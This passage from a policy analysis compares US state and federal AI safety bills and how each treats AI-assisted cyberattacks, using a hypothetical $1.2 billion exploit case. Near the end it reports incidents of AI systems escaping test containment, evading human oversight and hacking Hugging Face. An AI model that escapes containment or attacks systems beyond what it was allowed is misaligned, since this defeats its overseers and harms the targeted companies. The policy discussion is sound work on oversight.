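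SB 53 also has weaker rules on marginal risk than SB 1047 had. The sponsors of SB 1047 expected judges to ask whether the attacker would have succeeded without the model. Under SB 53, a model need only contribute materially, which may include giving a nerve-gas recipe to skilled attackers who could have written their own in a month. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill lists an exclusion for information that is publicly available outside foundation models, which are general-purpose models trained on broad data, so a developer cannot excuse its model's answer by showing that a rival's model gives the same one.

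### New York and Illinois

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act, a stronger bill than SB 53. It would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. But *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the bill counted a harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. Like SB 53, the bill covered crimes that a model committed without meaningful human intervention, and it had no separate clause on helping hackers.

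Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments replaced most of the text with language modelled on SB 53. The new text included the thresholds of more than 50 people and more than $1 billion, and the requirement that a cyberattack happen without meaningful human oversight. The amendments also removed the ban on release, the only part of the act that could have kept a model from the public.

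Illinois followed with SB 315, written by Representative Daniel Didech. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener lists him as one of the legislators who wrote the nation's first AI safety laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the federal FRONTIER Act, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws as "closely related" statutes. If SB 315 also limits assistance to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it has the same gap.

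### "Cyber weapon" in the FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released in June 2026. Unlike the state laws, the draft did not require the harm to come from a single incident, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That broader definition would have suited cybercrime, because attackers often use one method against many victims over several months.

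Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's provisions on advanced models as a separate bill, a pace that *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the bill has six sponsors, three from each party, and the House referred it to committee on 23 July.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, copies SB 53's thresholds and restores the single-incident requirement. It keeps the item on unsupervised cyberattacks but changes the item on weapons to cover "assistance that is not publicly available" in developing or releasing "a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, or cyber weapon".

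With the word "cyber", the definition again covers help to human attackers, because this item does not require the model to act alone. The drafters did not define "cyber weapon", so it is unclear how much of this help counts. A program that spreads between hospitals and wipes their computers would surely qualify. An exploit written for criminals probably would too, though security teams also write exploits to prove that a flaw is real. Phishing emails, stolen passwords and advice on negotiating a ransom probably would not qualify, even though some very costly attacks involve little else.

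Because the phrase appears alongside nuclear and biological weapons, a court might limit it to tools that can cause harm on a similar scale. That limit is less necessary here because the $1 billion threshold already excludes small attacks. The words "development or release" may limit the item more. Writing malware is development and launching it is arguably release, but guiding a criminal through a network after the break-in may be neither. In early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use. These findings are another hard case, because a mathematical method for breaking a code could do enormous damage but is knowledge that someone still has to turn into software.

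The bill has two provisions on public availability that do not quite match. One is an exclusion that, like SB 53's, disregards help from other foundation models. The other is in the weapons item, which requires assistance that "is not publicly available" and makes no exception for models. If anyone can download GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3 can write the same exploit, a developer could argue that the assistance is already public. The item would then test marginal risk against a baseline that rises with each open release. Read literally, it would even help a developer that had published its own weights, since everyone could then get the assistance. A court would probably reject that argument, but the drafters could have prevented it by repeating the words "other than a foundation model".

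### A $1.2 billion attack

Suppose that in 2027 a criminal group learns of a flaw in payment software that thousands of shops use, but cannot write a working exploit. It asks an open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to write one. The model produces an exploit that does not exist anywhere else and explains how to use it. The group picks the victims, launches the attack and demands ransoms. Nobody is hurt, but the attack causes $1.2 billion in property damage and losses.

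The damage is large enough to count under SB 53, but the model did nothing the law lists. It did not help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or carry out the attack itself, and it followed its user's instructions. The attack is therefore not a catastrophe of the kind the law addresses, and the developer did not have to plan for it. The same is true under the amended RAISE Act, and under SB 315 if it shares the definition. Under SB 1047, the exploit would probably have counted as precise instructions, but whether shop payments are critical infrastructure would still have been in dispute.

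The attack probably counts under the July FRONTIER Act because the exploit was a tool built for an attack, and the help was not public and contributed materially to the losses. The developer would have had to consider this danger beforehand and report the attack afterwards.

Small changes to the facts alter the result.

| What happens | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
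| The model writes the exploit and people run the attack | Not covered | Probably covered |
| The model only writes phishing emails, and people do the rest | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| The group tells the model to extort money from shops and leaves it alone all weekend | Covered | Covered |
| People run the attack, and $300 million of the cost is lost sales | Not covered | Possibly too small |
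| People use the exploit on 300 firms over six months, costing each $4 million | Not covered | Covered only if this is a "single incident" |

The bill counts damage to or loss of property, including intangible property. Destroyed data and stolen money should therefore count, but a fall in the victim's share price does not. Sales that a shop never made are harder to describe as lost property, and without them this attack costs $900 million and misses the threshold. Interrupted business can be a large part of the cost of a cyberattack, so a definition written for explosions and epidemics may undercount that cost.

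The last row describes a common pattern in cybercrime. SB 1047 expressly added related incidents together. The FRONTIER Act does not, so a prosecutor would have to argue that 300 break-ins are a single incident because one gang used the same exploit in all of them.

### What the state laws can do about a release

California cannot use SB 53 to block a model, even one that would attack infrastructure by itself.

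SB 53 can still hold large developers to limits they chose, because it penalises those that do not follow their own frameworks. If a developer writes that it will withhold any model able to take over a defended network without help, and then releases one, it risks a penalty of up to $1 million. But the developer sets the limit, so it can avoid this risk by promising less. The EU Code of Practice has a similar weakness, though its signatories have at least agreed not to release models whose risk is unacceptable.

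*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, quotes California's own expert report as saying that "Transparency alone is insufficient". Disclosure does reduce cyber risk in some cases. A hospital that learns which flaws a new model can exploit could patch them before an attack, and officials need to know what models can do before deciding whether to restrict them. But a warning on the day of release comes too late for anyone who needs weeks to install a patch.

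### How the FRONTIER Act would stop a model

The July FRONTIER Act combines disclosure with emergency orders. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. A new under secretary for AI security would advise on the decision, but the secretary could act without their agreement.

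The secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days based only on a preliminary determination. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand unless the danger is too urgent. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, where the secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. To extend the restriction, the secretary must issue a final order with written reasons. The final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at the time.

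Judges in Washington could overturn a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful. They could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. Violating either kind of order could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

This procedure is much more orderly than the private letter Anthropic received in June 2026, because Commerce would have to give the company its reasons and send the order to Congress within three days. The June controls lasted 18 days, however, and a provisional order could still shut a model down for that long before a judge reviewed the order.

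The bill would also allow federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through emergency orders. That would not clearly rule out another export-control letter, because a future secretary could say that the letter was about foreign spying or a hacking danger well below $1 billion.

Any one catastrophic risk is enough for an order, so hacking ability could justify one by itself. The secretary would have difficulty proving the size of the danger, because that would mean arguing from a test score to a loss of $1 billion. The Future of Life Institute had seen the same difficulty in SB 1047.

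Outside evaluators would supply some of the evidence. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a government-licensed "independent verification organization." The organization would judge whether the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks, so a developer could count the model's usefulness to defenders as a benefit. If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours.

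### The revised bill and its rivals

Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. There were two rival bills by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compared the three. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

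The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It still relies on independent evaluators and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte was still talking to Trahan but had not formally signed on to the new version.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gained new capabilities. A limit on hacking capabilities would give defenders more time between one model and the next, which no restriction on a single release can guarantee.

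Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would put the Trump administration's existing practice into law.

Anthropic had meanwhile written its own bill and shown it to lawmakers. Politico published the draft on 16 October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that to block a model, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court and make a detailed case that the model was dangerous. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

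| Proposal | Who decides | What they must show | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk, at first on a preliminary view | The developer can release the model |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce secretary, after tests by government evaluators | The model seems unacceptably dangerous | Developers must still put models through testing and meet federal standards |
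| MONITOR Act | The new regulator | The developer must obtain approval | The developer cannot release the model |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court | Commerce must prove its case to the court | The developer can release the model |

The last column may matter most when the evidence is weak, as it usually is for cyber harm. If tests cannot show whether a model would help cause a $1 billion attack, the MONITOR Act blocks the model's release, while Anthropic's draft allows it.

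The standards the regulator adopts would largely determine how the SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts treat the criminals in the $1.2 billion example. The SAFE AI draft makes developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That rule fits the July break-in at Hugging Face well, but it would probably not help the shops in the example, because the model did what its user asked and the user attacked the shops.

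Senators also tried to write a bipartisan bill. In mid-September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that negotiators wanted a duty of care and a power to block models, and would override state AI laws in return. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

### Open weights under the bills

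The July FRONTIER Act has no exemption for open-weight models. It defines deployment as making a model available for others to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, which includes publishing weights. It also lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification". A developer that had offered a model only through an API would need to publish a new transparency report before or when it released the weights.

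An emergency order could apply to a single channel of access, so the secretary could forbid downloads of a model but leave its API running. That would be the most useful order for an open-weight model, if it came in time. Evaluators would monitor the largest developers, and those with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue would have to report catastrophic risks from their models. But a smaller company could train a frontier model cheaply and publish its report and weights on the same day, so the secretary might not learn of the model until thousands of people had it.

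After release, an order would restrict fewer people than its wording suggests. It would apply to fine-tuned and compressed copies, and to later models trained largely on the original's outputs, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted together with them. A platform that kept hosting the developer's official download might fall into that last group. The gang in the example probably would not, nor would a stranger who had already downloaded the weights and was improving them independently.

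Hashim and colleagues mention no exemption for open weights in the other two bills. A licensing requirement and federal evaluators inside the company would each let the government act before the weights were public, but neither would have stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3 in China.

Anthropic's draft is least suited to open-weight models. A court can take weeks to hear a detailed technical case, and a closed model is still under its developer's control when the judge rules. With an open-weight model, Commerce would have to find the danger before release and persuade the judge to pause the release during the case. Otherwise the weights could already be public by the time Commerce won, too late for the ruling to block their release.

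### The evidence sponsors cite

Because of events in 2026, the federal bills rest on better evidence of cyber danger than SB 1047 did. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces the change in Washington's attitude to April, when Anthropic announced what Mythos could do. Until then, Trump administration officials had mostly dismissed national security risks from AI and tried to override state safety laws.

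Lawmakers then responded to the July incidents. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, another co-sponsor, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models to the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In September, a coalition wrote to Senate leaders that models had escaped human oversight and were "even committing cybersecurity crimes" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

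These incidents were attacks on real companies, and they show that a model can do harm nobody asked it to do. They are good evidence for containment rules and for SB 53's existing clause on unsupervised cyberattacks, but they provide little evidence about the FRONTIER Act's "cyber weapon" clause because no criminal was asking for help.

Evidence about people who misuse models fits that clause better. In its paper on SB 53, Americans for Responsible Innovation cites the spying campaign run with Claude and reports by Google and OpenAI on malicious users. The government tests of GLM-5.3 and Epoch AI's Firefox experiment would strengthen the argument because they show that a model anyone can download can write working exploits. None of this evidence shows a single incident that caused close to $1 billion in damage. That does not make the threshold wrong, because a law against catastrophes should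 not have to wait for one, but the claim that these exploits will lead to a catastrophe is still a forecast.

### Disputes over the bills

The longest argument has been about preempting state laws. The Great American AI Act would have blocked state rules on developing AI models for three years. Bullock thought it was the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful overall because it would override so many state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group found the bill's protections too weak. The July FRONTIER Act narrowed the preemption to state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte argues that developers need one national standard instead of differing state laws.

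The California and New York laws that the federal bill would have overridden leave out help to human hackers, while the bill would have covered at least some of it. States would have traded a narrower definition of cyber harm for a broader one, but lost the chance to extend their own laws to cover such help. The revised bill drops the override, so a developer might have to work with both definitions, though a company that plans for the broader one will usually satisfy the narrower one.

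A second dispute is over how much to trust the official who decides. After the June letter, Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved. Hashim accepts that the company was protecting itself from a "capricious executive branch", but thinks the draft would make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now. Nathan Calvin, now at the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the court would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. That omission is hard to defend for cyber risk, because the people harmed, such as a hospital's patients, would not be in court.

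The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk, and would not let the Commerce Department define what counts as safe. Hashim credits it with good rules on company security and on models that escape containment. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

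Another concern is that evaluators could certify themselves under Anthropic's draft. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by licensing evaluators and requiring them to be independent of the industry. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argued in comments carried by Capitol Releases that competing evaluators can keep up with the technology better than fixed rules can. That could help with hacking tests, where a faulty setting once made GLM-5.3 look almost harmless. But competition works only if evaluators gain more from finding dangers than from keeping their clients.

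The SAFE AI Act avoids that conflict by using government testers, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, they will match today's best closed models long before then. The draft's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately. It would cover the worst cases if officials can recognise them before the testing system is in place.

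Congress had passed none of these bills by early December. Its current term ends in early January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.
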